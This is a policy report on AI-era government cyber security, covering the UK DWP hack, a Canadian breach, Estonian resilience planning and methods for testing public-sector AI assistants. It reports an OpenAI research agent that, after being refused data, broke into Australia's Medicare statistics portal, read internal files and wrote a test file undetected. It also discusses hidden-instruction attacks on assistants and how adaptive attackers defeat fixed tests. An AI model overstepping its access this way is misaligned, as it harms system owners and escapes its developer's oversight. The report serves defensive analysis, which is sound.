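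About 2.5 million payments a day continued during the shutdown. Some claimants still reported missing or late payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). The department has not explained these reports, but a payment system can keep running while lacking information it needs. Self-employed people on Universal Credit, for example, must report their earnings every month. With online services down, they had to do this at a jobcentre or by phone, according to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

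The DWP moved staff to its phone lines to cope. Reports on Monday 30 November and early Tuesday put the number at 600. By Tuesday evening it was 1,400, according to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*, which draws on reporting by The Register.

Some internal systems, including those staff use to administer Universal Credit, were working again by Tuesday. Universal Credit came back online on Wednesday 2 December, six days after the shutdown, but the pension and disability services stayed down, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*. Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that the department was still warning a day later that access might be intermittent.

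As far as anyone has said, the department itself took these services down, not the attackers, giving up availability to protect confidentiality. That may well have been right, since some of the affected systems held personal data. But it means that an intruder can cut millions of people off from a service by getting far enough to alarm the defenders. If AI makes intrusions more common, states will face this choice more often.

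### The evidence that AI was involved

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer he said, "we are confirming that it ...". Downing Street said only that day that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the DWP, told the Commons that his department believed AI tools had enabled the attack. Martin (2026) reports these statements in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*.

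Downing Street's wording fits the public evidence best. Speed alone proves little, because attackers have for decades used fast automated software with no AI. The "nature" of the activity could be much better evidence, for example if the intruder had adapted to each new obstacle within seconds, but nobody in government has described it. Officials may have good evidence they can't publish, and if so, "confirming" could turn out to be accurate.

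The government has not said which AI tools the attackers used, or whether AI assisted human hackers or ran the attack itself. It has not named a suspect, explained how the attackers got in, or said which agency concluded that AI was involved. By the end of November, the department had found no evidence of data loss but was still investigating whether anyone had accessed or removed information. In another written answer to the UK Parliament, it said it had not estimated the cost. McFadden would not promise to disclose everything later, because he thought too much detail could help future attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold how the attackers got in, but a weak one for withholding the cost or the number of people affected.

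Burnham also told MPs that Britain's NCSC had logged more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026). This comparison is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, because it could describe a rise from three attacks in six months to four in one month, or from 300 to 400. Analysts may also have become quicker to label an attack as AI-assisted.

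Canada made a similar claim on the same day. Its foreign minister said that unauthorised activity on government networks "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools (Global Affairs Canada, *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach*, 2026). The activity had gone on for several weeks. While following it up, officials discovered a breach in NEXCOL, the online system that exporters use to apply for permits, including permits for military goods. The foreign ministry learned of the breach on 25 November, and officials took the system offline and restored it by 28 November.

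Canada has not said who the attackers were, what they took, which other systems they reached or why it suspects AI. Its statement adds only a little support to Britain's. The two countries share intelligence closely, so their officials may have relied on the same evidence or assumptions.

### The Medicare intrusion

The intrusion into an Australian health portal is much better documented, mainly because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these documents.

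Early on Friday 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without an account or a password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings. It also wrote a small test file to the server and read it back.

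OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or login details, or that it had deleted anything or kept its access. The portal holds statistics, not medical files, so the possible harm to confidentiality was limited. The test file is worrying despite its small size, because writing it violated the server's integrity. An intruder who can write to a server that publishes official statistics may be able to change them.

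The intrusion took about an hour at most, but the news took more than three months to reach the public.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
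| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |
| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed billions of agent runs from training and testing. It then waited about four weeks before emailing Services Australia, at 2.42 a.m., through a mailbox for public tip-offs. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later, during a daily check. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the manner of the notification unacceptable.

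The dates support his claim, since 83 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI wrote. But Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion during those 83 days either. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the security researcher Ax Sharma called both sides' failure to detect it the main lesson of the case. Sharma added that if a company with OpenAI's resources can't see in real time what its agent is doing to someone else's system, other organisations should assume they can't either, unless they monitor their agents as they run.

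*AI Agents Tried to Hack US and Canadian Government Sites* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that researchers also found failed hacking attempts by AI agents on government websites in the US and Canada, and links them to automated searches for public data. Research agents are likely to visit government websites because governments publish a great deal of data. It is unknown how often agents respond to a refusal by trying to break in. Failed attempts leave few signs, and even the successful one in Australia went unnoticed for weeks.

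### Why the two kinds of case need different remedies

If the British government is right, a person chose to attack the DWP. That person will hide and won't report the intrusion, so the state has to detect it itself. They will also try again if they benefit from it. Police and intelligence services can try to identify the attacker, and the government can then prosecute, impose sanctions or expel diplomats. An AI company can help by closing the attacker's account, as Anthropic did in the espionage case, but this works only if the attacker uses the company's hosted model rather than running an open-weight one.

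Threats of punishment would not have deterred the Medicare agent, and OpenAI had not wanted it to break in. But OpenAI is easy to find, has records of what its agent did, and has a strong interest in staying on good terms with governments. The obvious remedies are therefore for the developer to restrict what an agent may contact during research and training, stop the agent when it starts probing a server, and tell the server's owner promptly if something goes wrong.

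Monitoring would probably help more than a reporting deadline. If the law had required OpenAI to notify Australia within three days of recording the incident, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the deadline wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before that, because a company can't report something it hasn't noticed. If OpenAI had watched the agent as it worked, it could have stopped the intrusion or reported it the same day. A deadline is still worth having, along with a contact point that someone checks at night.

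Criminal law fits the Medicare case badly. Albanese asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. Hacking offences generally require knowledge or intent, and here it is hard to say who had either. The researchers asked for information about medical spending, and the agent isn't a person. Holding developers liable for negligence seems more promising, since a court could ask whether it was reasonable to give an agent without the usual safeguards open access to the internet.

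A portal's owner can't always tell at first whether an intruder is a spy or a stray research agent. The server logs might look the same, and a caught spy could claim to be running a research agent. Estonia's planned ID numbers for AI agents would help only with agents that use them, and the Medicare agent got in without identifying itself. The owner should therefore treat every intrusion as hostile until it learns otherwise. Fixing the flaw keeps out both kinds of intruder.

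### Old weaknesses and faster attacks

Shortly before the DWP attack, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks but stressed that they weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness. It concluded that organisations needed to do basic things well, such as installing fixes and controlling who can log in. If attackers use old weaknesses, defenders already know how to remove them, and once an agency has fixed a flaw, attackers can't use it however fast they work.

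The NCSC's observation is less comforting than it sounds, because governments have known about these basics for decades and still haven't managed them. In January 2026, the British government published a plan for its own cyber security and admitted that its earlier approach had failed. It said its target of protecting every government organisation from known vulnerabilities by 2030 was impossible. Many old weaknesses did little harm because no attacker had the time to find them all, but cheap AI agents remove that protection long before 2030.

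The opposing argument, that AI attacks are too fast for defences that depend on people, is true of some defences. An agency that needs three weeks to test and approve each fix will often install it too late. Responding to an alarm can also take too long. Services Australia first read OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday, although the email described what the agent had done. Four days is not unusual for an agency checking a tip-off, but an attacker working at machine speed could do a great deal of harm in that time.

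Other basic measures work equally well however fast an attack is. An agency can take a server off the public internet if outsiders don't need it, require a physical security key for staff logins, and separate its systems so that an intruder in one can't reach the next. The NCSC's advice and the argument from speed therefore conflict less than they seem to. The basics are still the right place to start, but those that don't require staff to react to an attack deserve priority.

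Some intruders will get in anyway, and software may have to respond before a person can. Automatic responses can also do harm, because detectors make mistakes. Estonia's X-Road carries roughly 12 million queries a day. If a detector wrongly flagged one query in a million, and every alarm disconnected an agency, Estonia would lose an agency about twelve times a day. It makes more sense to let software take small, reversible steps, such as blocking one account or isolating one server, and to let people decide whether to close a whole benefits service.

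The NCSC's observation also describes the attacks of autumn 2026 and may not hold for long. AI can find new flaws as well as old ones, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses even in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Defenders can use such models to search their own systems first. But they must also fix the flaws they find, and an agency that already has a backlog of known flaws will need more people to fix them or more trust in AI to do it.

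## How can a public body tell whether its AI is secure enough?

A public body can only judge whether an AI system is secure enough for a particular task, because no test can show that a system will withstand every attack. The judgment depends on how much harm an attack could still do with the safeguards in place, and on whether anyone would notice the harm and could correct it. A language model may be secure enough to explain when to apply for a benefit, but not to edit the employment register.

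### Listing the systems

A public body first needs an inventory of its AI systems, because it can't protect a system it doesn't know it has. The UK government told Parliament in November 2026 that it had no central tracking of the AI models its departments use. A single department can sometimes answer questions about its own models. On 18 November an MP asked Britain's benefits department, the DWP, whether it used any open-weight model from a developer based in China, and eight days later it said it did not, according to the written answer on the UK Parliament site. If someone found a backdoor in a popular model, the government would have to put a similar question to every department. Eight days is longer than the five that attackers needed on average in 2023 to exploit a newly fixed flaw, though written questions are not urgent and departments could presumably answer faster in an emergency.

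A department could truthfully give the same answer as the DWP even if it used a Chinese open-weight model that a company outside China had trained further and published under a new name. An inventory should therefore record what a model was built from as well as who supplied it.

When an MP asked early in 2026 whether the government kept a register of AI systems, the minister pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Under this standard, departments publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts with the public, according to a parliamentary answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Departments have had to comply since February 2024, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The public repository holds 157 records, which describe what each tool does, who owns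 and supplied it, what data it uses and how people oversee it. These details help citizens who want to know how a department reached a decision.

The records leave out too much to be a reliable guide to security. The culture department, for example, uses AI to summarise documents and emails, draft meeting notes and analyse long reports, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*. Most of these uses do not involve making decisions about citizens or interacting with them, so they can fall outside the standard. But a tool that summarises emails processes text from strangers, and the best-documented attacks on office assistants, such as EchoLeak, exploited this. The rollout is also still under way, so a missing record may only mean that a department is late.

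The standard was written for public accountability, so none of this is a fault in it. But published records can't list every connection and every failed test without helping attackers, so the government also needs a confidential inventory. In some parts of government, that inventory would have little to build on. After a freedom of information request, Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information.

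Estonia has an outdated public list of AI solutions and a standard form for describing an algorithm. The form for the state chatbot, *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade Bürokratt*, briefly describes it and lists RIA as responsible for development and technical support. That is a good start, but one form can't cover all ten public bodies that used the chatbot. Each body needs its own entry listing the documents its copy retrieves and the people who can edit them.

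### What each system can read and change

The most useful part of an inventory describes access. An entry for the assistant that reads letters at the Unemployment Insurance Fund, the invented example from earlier, might look like this.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The head of claims |
| Which model? | A commercial language model, with its version number |
| Who supplies it? | The model's developer, a cloud company and the firm that built the assistant |
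| What can it read? | Uploaded letters and the claimant's own file |
| What can it change? | Nothing; it proposes a reason for the dismissal |
| Who can put text in front of it? | Claimants, employers and anyone who emails the Fund |
| What happens to its answer? | An officer compares it with the register |

The Fund should fill in the rows on access by checking what the assistant's account can do, because a supplier's description may be out of date. An office assistant often inherits its user's permissions, so if an officer can open files she doesn't need, her assistant can too. The *AI risk assessment* (2026) from NCSC Ireland, the Irish cyber security agency, singles out AI agents because they work with elevated credentials and can act at scale.

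The last row matters because two agencies can use the same output very differently. *Algorithmic bias risk management* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025), a method for Estonia's justice and digital ministry, includes a question about whether the user simply confirms the machine's recommendation or thinks before the final decision. The question is meant to find bias, but it applies equally to security.

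Someone also has to be responsible for the entry. According to the National Audit Office of Estonia, the Estonian Information Security Standard gives an organisation's IT department the main responsibility for securing AI, but management, the security officer, the data protection officer, the compliance manager and the developer share it. The auditors think all these people need to be involved, but each can easily assume that another has done the check. Guidance from US and partner agencies in 2024, available from the FBI's cybercrime centre IC3, avoids this by making the person who is accountable for the organisation's cyber security accountable for its AI too.

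### Deciding which harms matter

RIA commissioned Cybernetica, an Estonian security company, to develop a method for assessing AI risks, and published it on 27 May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Estonia*. According to Kamm's *Cybernetica supports the Estonian government in introducing secure artificial intelligence*, the method combines an analysis of risks and countermeasures with an overview of the law, a guide to the stages of introducing AI, and a worksheet. The worksheet helps an organisation work out how it obtains and runs its AI, then assess the risks and choose countermeasures.

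The risks depend on how the Fund runs its AI. For instance, a supplier can withdraw a model that the Fund calls over the internet, but not one that the Fund has downloaded. Once the Fund knows which setup it has, it can drop many risks from the list and concentrate on the rest.

Cybernetica wrote the guide with companies in mind, so a public body has to adapt it. A shop that accepts some risk of failure may lose customers to a competitor, but people claiming benefits can't switch to another office. The guide also takes a broad view of security. Bogdanov, who co-wrote it, includes discrimination and the ecological footprint of computing. This makes an agency less likely to overlook a harm, but the agency must then rank the harms, because a stolen medical file deserves more attention than a high electricity bill.

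The 2025 bias method, also from Cybernetica, is separate from the 2024 study and does not cover security, but its procedure is more detailed. The owner first fills in a "passport" that identifies the system and the version under review. The team then describes the main ways people use the AI, ideally between one and seven, evaluates the threats in each and decides how to treat them. A security team could use this procedure almost unchanged. Bogdanov and colleagues also argue against refusing to accept any remaining risk, because a life without risk is "either fundamentally impossible or prohibitively expensive".

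In the Estonian audit office's survey, 29 of 48 organisations said they had assessed the risks of AI, and organisations mostly rated their systems as low-risk. That rating is probably right for software that identifies animals in trail-camera pictures. But an organisation that rates a system by how it normally behaves will underestimate the risk. The auditors want each risk assessment to describe the greatest harm a security breach could cause. This is a better starting point for assessing an assistant that usually seems harmless.

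A team also needs common names for attacks, so that its testers and suppliers use the same terms. The usual reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), from the US standards institute NIST. Its 2025 edition draws on more than 400 publications. It sorts attacks first by whether the target makes predictions or generates text and images, and then by the attacker's goal, such as breaking a service, corrupting its results or stealing private data.

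This sorting can give one attack several names. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that the NIST report numbers "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" separately, though they describe the same attack with different aims, and gives model poisoning three numbers. Two agencies could therefore log the same hidden instruction in a letter under different headings, which would make their combined figures misleading. Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks by technique instead, which is simpler for a benefits office. Neither scheme shows which attacks matter most to the Fund, because that depends on the access in the table.

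### Baseline controls

The Estonian standard has a module on AI systems with 22 measures on topics such as planning, checks on models and their inputs and outputs, confidential data and incident management. The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, has a similar purpose, with 13 principles that run from design to disposal. Under these principles, developers and operators should identify and protect their data and models, secure their supply chain, test systems before release, monitor them in use and delete data and models properly at the end.

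ETSI, a European standards body, built on the code with a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025 and then a European Standard, EN 304 223. An agency can cite version 2.1.1 of the standard in a contract. The version matters because guidance can link to outdated documents. For example, the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* links to the 2023 edition of NIST's report, which the 2025 edition has replaced.

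These documents are good at preventing operators from overlooking a whole area of work, but they leave amounts and thresholds to judgement. The code calls for testing a system before use and recommends independent testers, but it doesn't set how many attacks they should try, how skilled they should be or what attack success rate is acceptable. Leaving these open is reasonable because the answers differ between a chatbot and a tax register, but it also means that two agencies can follow the code and reach very different levels of security.

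Estonia's audit found that organisations mostly used easier checks. Among the 20 that had built AI, 18 collected feedback from users, 17 had a person check the results, 15 validated their data and 11 reviewed the code. Only six used independent testing and four ran regular audits. The auditors knew of no security incident involving AI in Estonia's public sector, but that is less reassuring given these figures, because user feedback wouldn't reveal, for example, an email that made an AI assistant leak a file and left no sign in its reply.

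### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers send the Fund's assistant 300 letters with hidden instructions, and none of them works. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the attacks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% would therefore produce such a clean result only about one time in twenty. To find the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence, set the chance equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

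*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If all 300 attacks in a test fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is 0.99%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 failed attacks in a row. If one of the 300 attacks had worked, the bound would be about 1.6%.

Test attacks, like real ones, are often not independent, because testers commonly reword a few basic tricks. If 300 letters are variations on ten tricks, and all the versions of a trick tend to fail together, the test is closer to ten trials than 300. If all ten fail, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as 26%. An agency should therefore ask how many different methods the testers tried.

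Even with 300 independent letters, the bound covers only attacks of the kind the testers drew on. An attacker who adapts keeps changing his letter until it works, and then uses that version. The test estimates the average success rate over a set of attacks, which can be tiny even when the best attack, which is what the attacker is looking for, works every time.

If one attack wording in 10,000 always succeeds, a test with 300 random wordings will miss it 97% of the time and give an upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate. An attacker who can try 30,000 wordings on his own copy of the assistant has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and he can then use it to succeed every time. This is why defences that stopped nearly every fixed attack could still fail against the adapted attacks that Nasr and colleagues used, and why running more fixed trials would not have solved the problem.

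A better test lets skilled people adapt their attacks. The agency gives them the documentation, shows them what the filters block and pays them for a set amount of time. Their report should include how much time and access they had, their best attack and how long it took to find. If good testers with full access fail for two weeks, the result can't be turned into a percentage, but it is far better evidence of security than 300 failed attacks from a public list.

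The Fund can also run a test that doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's wording. Testers replace the language model with a simple program that issues the most harmful commands they can think of, such as opening another claimant's file, changing the reason for dismissal, or sending the file to an outside address. The surrounding software should refuse every one. An assistant with few tools can issue only a few kinds of command, so testers can cover them fairly thoroughly. If the software passes, no letter can cause those actions through the model, however it is worded, unless the software has a flaw the testers missed. The test doesn't cover false summaries, because the model can produce them without issuing a forbidden command.

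Many agencies will need outside help to judge whether their AI is secure enough. In a survey for the UK National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), 70% of the public bodies that responded said a lack of skills was a barrier to adopting AI.

### Conditions for use

Test results become useful when the agency decides beforehand what they would permit. Suppose the Fund receives 100,000 letters a year, and one in a thousand contains a hidden instruction from someone who tries once and gives up. With a success rate of at most 1%, it should expect at most

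100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1

successful attack a year. If success means a wrong summary that an officer compares with the register, the Fund can probably accept this. If it means that a stranger receives someone's medical certificate, once a year may be too often, and the Fund should remove the assistant's access to certificates before it worries about the model. The share of hostile letters is a guess, though, and it could jump if a working trick spread online. For attackers who adapt, the Fund should plan on the assumption that they will eventually succeed.

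The conditions should be specific. The Fund might let the assistant read letters but not change records, require an officer to open the original whenever the summary and register disagree, and stop using the assistant if an attack reaches another person's file. The UK government's AI Playbook emphasises human validation for high-risk decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025). Human validation helps only if the official has the time and information to disagree with the AI.

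Staff also need to know the conditions for using AI. Of the organisations surveyed in Estonia, 41 used ready-made foreign AI, and 33 had no internal rules for using it correctly and securely. At least 26 of the 41 therefore had no rules, since only seven of the organisations surveyed used no foreign tools. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *What should we know about AI risks?* (2026) recommends a clear policy and training for staff who share information with AI tools. An organisation without rules can write a page of them in an afternoon.

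A test result also applies only to the version tested. Someone has to decide whether to retest when the supplier changes the model, as Anthropic did when it brought Fable 5 back with a new filter, or when the agency connects it to another database.

### Contract terms

An agency that buys its AI can check only what the supplier lets it check, so it has to agree on those checks before signing. Public buyers in the EU can use model clauses. The Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) for high-risk AI are available in Estonian, but they are based on the proposed EU AI Act rather than the final law, so a buyer should look for the later revision. The clauses don't cover matters such as payment and liability, so the buyer attaches them to a contract that does.

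The right to audit should include permission to run test attacks on the service, because many suppliers' ordinary terms forbid them. A large company may refuse to let a small country's benefits office inspect its systems, and the office has little power to insist. The office can still ask for a recent report by independent testers that describes their methods and the version they tested, and several agencies buying together could ask for more.

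The contract should state what counts as an incident, when the reporting period starts and whom the supplier must tell. If only confirmed data theft counts, the agency won't hear about an attack that changed one of the AI's answers. If the reporting period starts only when the supplier has finished its investigation, notice can take months. The contract should also require the supplier to keep the logs the agency would need for its own investigation. An incident clause would not have covered the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI's agent was not providing a service to the portal, so legal duties have to cover such cases.

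The exit terms determine whether the agency can leave its supplier. It needs its data, instructions, test cases and logs in a form that another system can use, proof that the supplier has deleted its copies, and enough warning before the supplier retires a model. The test cases are easy to forget, but without them the agency would have to start its security testing from scratch with the next supplier. No exit clause can stop a government from ordering a model offline overnight, but an agency that already holds these materials can switch to another system faster when that happens.

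### Watching the service and reporting incidents

After launch, the agency should monitor what the assistant tries to do as well as what it answers. If an assistant that normally opens one file per claim suddenly tries to open forty, that deserves attention even if the software refuses every request. The agency can also send a few harmless test attacks through the live service every week. If the filters stop catching them, something has changed, perhaps through an unannounced update. Monitoring should continue until the system is removed. The Irish assessment recommends securing a system that is about to close as rigorously as one in full use, since an old chatbot may still have access to a database long after people stop checking it.

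Estonia's standard requires institutions to be ready to detect, report, resolve, escalate and document incidents. For AI, the record should include the version of the model, the text it processed, the action it attempted and whether other software stopped it. Blocked attempts are worth recording too, because they may be the only warning before a successful one. Citizens need an easy way to report problems, since a claimant who misses a deadline because of a chatbot may be the first to discover that someone edited the chatbot's sources.

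Shared records would let one agency learn from attacks on another, but the existing databases are not yet good enough for this. Krawczyk and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents in March 2026, so counting reports would overstate the number of incidents roughly fourfold. The entries nearly always name the system and the organisation that used it, but contributors often leave out the optional fields that defenders need most, which cover what went wrong technically and whether anyone intended it. A government could require its own agencies to fill in these fields and share them confidentially, whether or not it later made them public.

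### Whether certificates measure paperwork

Critics object that certification shows only whether an organisation has the right documents. Some guidance is open to this criticism. *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends documented audit policies, standard templates, a communication plan and a review at least once a year. An agency could do all of this and still run an assistant that follows instructions in any email it reads. Writing the policies may even make the system less secure if it takes up the time of staff who could have tested it.

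The objection is right about resistance to attack, which only an attack can test, but it is less convincing about the rest of the work. Inventories, lists of permissions, contracts and incident logs are all paperwork. When someone finds a backdoor in a model, an agency with good records can find every system that uses the model within an hour. Without those records, even an agency with excellent testers has to start by asking around. Judging by the British and Estonian evidence, many public bodies still lack this basic paperwork.

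A certificate should count only as evidence about what the assessor examined. A review of the supplier's procedures is some evidence that the supplier will notice a flaw and fix it in an orderly way, but hardly any evidence that the product will ignore an instruction hidden in a letter. A buyer can usually find out what was examined by asking for the assessor's report and checking which attacks the assessor tried, on which version and when. If the report lists no attacks, the buyer still has to do the testing.

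## How can a digital state keep working when part of it fails?

A digital state can keep working when part of it fails if it has decided beforehand which functions to save first and has a second way of performing them. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) set out Estonia's most detailed plan for this in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a white paper they call a doctrine. Four of the ten authors work for the Estonian state, including the head of RIA, and two work for banks. Two more, including the first author, work for Nortal, a software company that could win contracts if governments followed the paper's advice. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs offers the paper as a contribution to debate, so it isn't official policy yet.

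The doctrine is meant to make attacks "non-decisive". An attacker may still take a service down, but without causing a crisis that paralyses the country, and the attacker loses more than they gain. Raieste and colleagues argue that hostile states attack democracies mainly to make them look broken to their own citizens. If the benefits website fails on Monday, but people can still claim by phone and Tuesday's payments arrive, the attacker has achieved little.

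They propose six policies, the last of which concerns openness with the public. Under the other five, the state would:

1. choose the functions that must not fail;
2. harden the trust services, the shared systems that prove who acted and what is authentic;
3. set minimum security rules that a regulator can enforce;
4. give defenders legal authority in advance to act within hours, subject to later review by a court;
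5. plan its cyber workforce as some countries plan their military reserves, from full-time specialists to volunteers.

### Which functions come first

Raieste and colleagues sort functions into three tiers by how long the country can do without them.

| Tier | Examples | Tolerable outage |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable State | Population register, national identity, court and property registers, control of electricity and water, emergency lines, core payments | Minutes |
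| Essential services | Taxes and benefits, customs, transport, most health care | Hours to days |
| Wider economy | Small companies, local-government back offices | Best effort, with limits |

Raieste and colleagues propose placing a function in the top tier only if even a short outage would directly endanger lives, public order, the constitutional order, the state's authority, the settlement of payments or the whole country's trust. Political importance is not enough, and a service that can run acceptably in a reduced form doesn't qualify. They want the law to fix the list and limit its length, because protecting every function equally would leave none of them well protected.

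The property register needs top-tier protection for its integrity more than for its availability. If it closed for a day, some house sales would be late, but if someone secretly changed who owned what, the damage could be enormous. A state would do better to limit both how long each function may be down and how long an error in it may go unnoticed.

For every top-tier function, the state would record what the function depends on, who supplies it and what would replace it. The state could run the function itself, regulate a domestic supplier, share capacity with allies, or buy from a commercial supplier under a contract that lets it audit the supplier and leave. Benefits are in the middle tier, but a benefit claim also depends on identity, registers and payments, which are in the top tier.

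Raieste and colleagues also want a regulator that can "ground" an unsafe top-tier system, as an aviation authority grounds aircraft. The regulator could order the operator to suspend the system or switch to a tested fallback, such as another identity provider. The order would have a time limit, and a court could review it quickly. The power would be of little use without a fallback, because the regulator could only choose between keeping a faulty login service running and having no login service. It also wouldn't cover a benefits office's AI assistant, so the office needs its own way to switch the assistant off.

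Raieste and colleagues would let AI contain minor incidents by itself, within rules set beforehand. Under the policy on speed, the regulator would cap the number of internet-facing entry points and privileged accounts each regulated body may have, and lower the cap every year. This may be more useful than automated defence because it doesn't depend on detecting an attack in time.

### Trust services as a target

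The doctrine calls the trust services the National Trust Backbone and divides them into six layers. The woman claiming unemployment benefit depends on all of them:

- **Digital identity** establishes that she is the person logging in.
- **Signatures** prove that she authorised the claim.
- **Registers** hold the facts that decide it, such as why her last job ended.
- **Secure exchange**, which in Estonia is X-Road, carries those facts to the Unemployment Insurance Fund.
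- **Audit and redress** let her see who looked at her data and challenge misuse.
- **Protected hosting** provides the data centres and cloud services on which the rest run.

An attacker who breaks the identity layer can file a claim in someone else's name. One who gets into a register can change the outcome of a claim without altering the claim itself, and one who erases the logs can prevent anyone from working out what happened.

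To protect the registers, Raieste and colleagues want the authority that makes an important entry to sign it and chain it to earlier ones by including a digital fingerprint of the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain from that point on, and other agencies can detect this without trusting the register's operator. Like X-Road's signatures, the chain protects entries whether or not they are true.

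Sharing these services makes strong protection affordable. Suppose 1,000 organisations each spend 20,000 euros a year securing their own login system. Together they spend 20 million euros, but an attacker who targets one faces only 20,000 euros' worth of defence. If they put half the money into a single shared service, the attacker faces 10 million euros' worth, or 500 times as much.

However, a shared service is also a more valuable target. Breaking it could give access to 1,000 organisations instead of one, so success might be worth 1,000 times as much to an attacker. Spending 500 times as much on defence is enough only if it makes success 1,000 times harder, and security spending doesn't guarantee that. Raieste and colleagues want to harden these services "past the point where breaking them is affordable", but a foreign intelligence service can afford to spend a great deal on an attack.

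They recognise that a shared service becomes the most valuable target. They propose keeping the layers separate, so that one compromise can't take down more than one, and using several products and kinds of cryptography within each. This seems better than returning to 1,000 weak login systems, but it makes the quality of the alternatives crucial. Estonia had to rely on its alternatives in 2017.

### The identity-card flaw of 2017

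On 30 August 2017, an international team of researchers told RIA that the chip in more than half of Estonia's ID-cards produced weak keys. The cards used RSA, a common method of signing and encrypting. An RSA key starts from two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, which in these cards had about 300 digits each. Their product,

*N* = *pq*,

is public. Anyone can use *N* to check the cardholder's signature, but forging one requires *p* and *q*, and working them out from *N* normally takes far too long to be practical.

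Large primes are hard for a small chip to find, so the manufacturer, Infineon, used a shortcut. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, an account by engineers who worked on the repair, explains that all the chip's primes followed a pattern. In the usual notation it is

*p* = *kM* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*),

where *M* is the product of the first 126 primes and "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. Everyone could know *M*, so only *k* and *a* were secret.

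There were still about 2²⁵⁴ possible values of *a*, too many to try. But a method invented by Don Coppersmith can recover a whole prime from partial information equal to about a quarter of the bits of *N*. The researchers therefore replaced *M* with a smaller number that divides it, which still gave them enough information and reduced the candidates to about 2³⁴, or 17 billion. A computer could apply Coppersmith's method to each candidate until it found *p*.

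Breaking one card took a single processor about 140 years, or a thousand processors 51 days, and used about $1,000 of electricity. At that price, breaking 750,000 cards would have cost $750 million, but someone who wanted to forge one judge's signature had to break only that judge's card.

In its first public announcement, *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip*, RIA said that the possible vulnerability affected almost 750,000 cards and that it had restricted access to the database of public keys. Later counts were about 800,000. RIA said on 5 September that the risk was not enough to cancel the cards, according to *Estonian eID article* (2017) by EDRi, a European digital-rights group.

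A software update was ready on 25 October. On 3 November, 65 days after the researchers' warning, the Police and Border Guard Board suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, which made them unusable online until their owners updated them. The prime minister said the state could not afford identity theft, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*.

The Board took a risk by delaying the suspension, because cardholders remained exposed while more people learned of the flaw. But if it had suspended the cards in September, hundreds of thousands of people would have lost their digital identity with no quick way to restore it. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports no known abuse. A few cases could have escaped notice because a forged signature would have looked genuine, but nothing suggests large-scale theft.

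### What kept the services open

When the chip in Estonia's newer ID-cards proved faulty, most people's fallback was the same card with different cryptography. Raieste and colleagues say the country kept functioning because it had more than one way to prove who someone was, but that is only part of the explanation. Mobile-ID, which didn't use the faulty chip, had just 160,000 users in December 2017, even after gaining 26,000, while people had used 520,000 ID-cards electronically that year. Older cards with a different chip also still worked.

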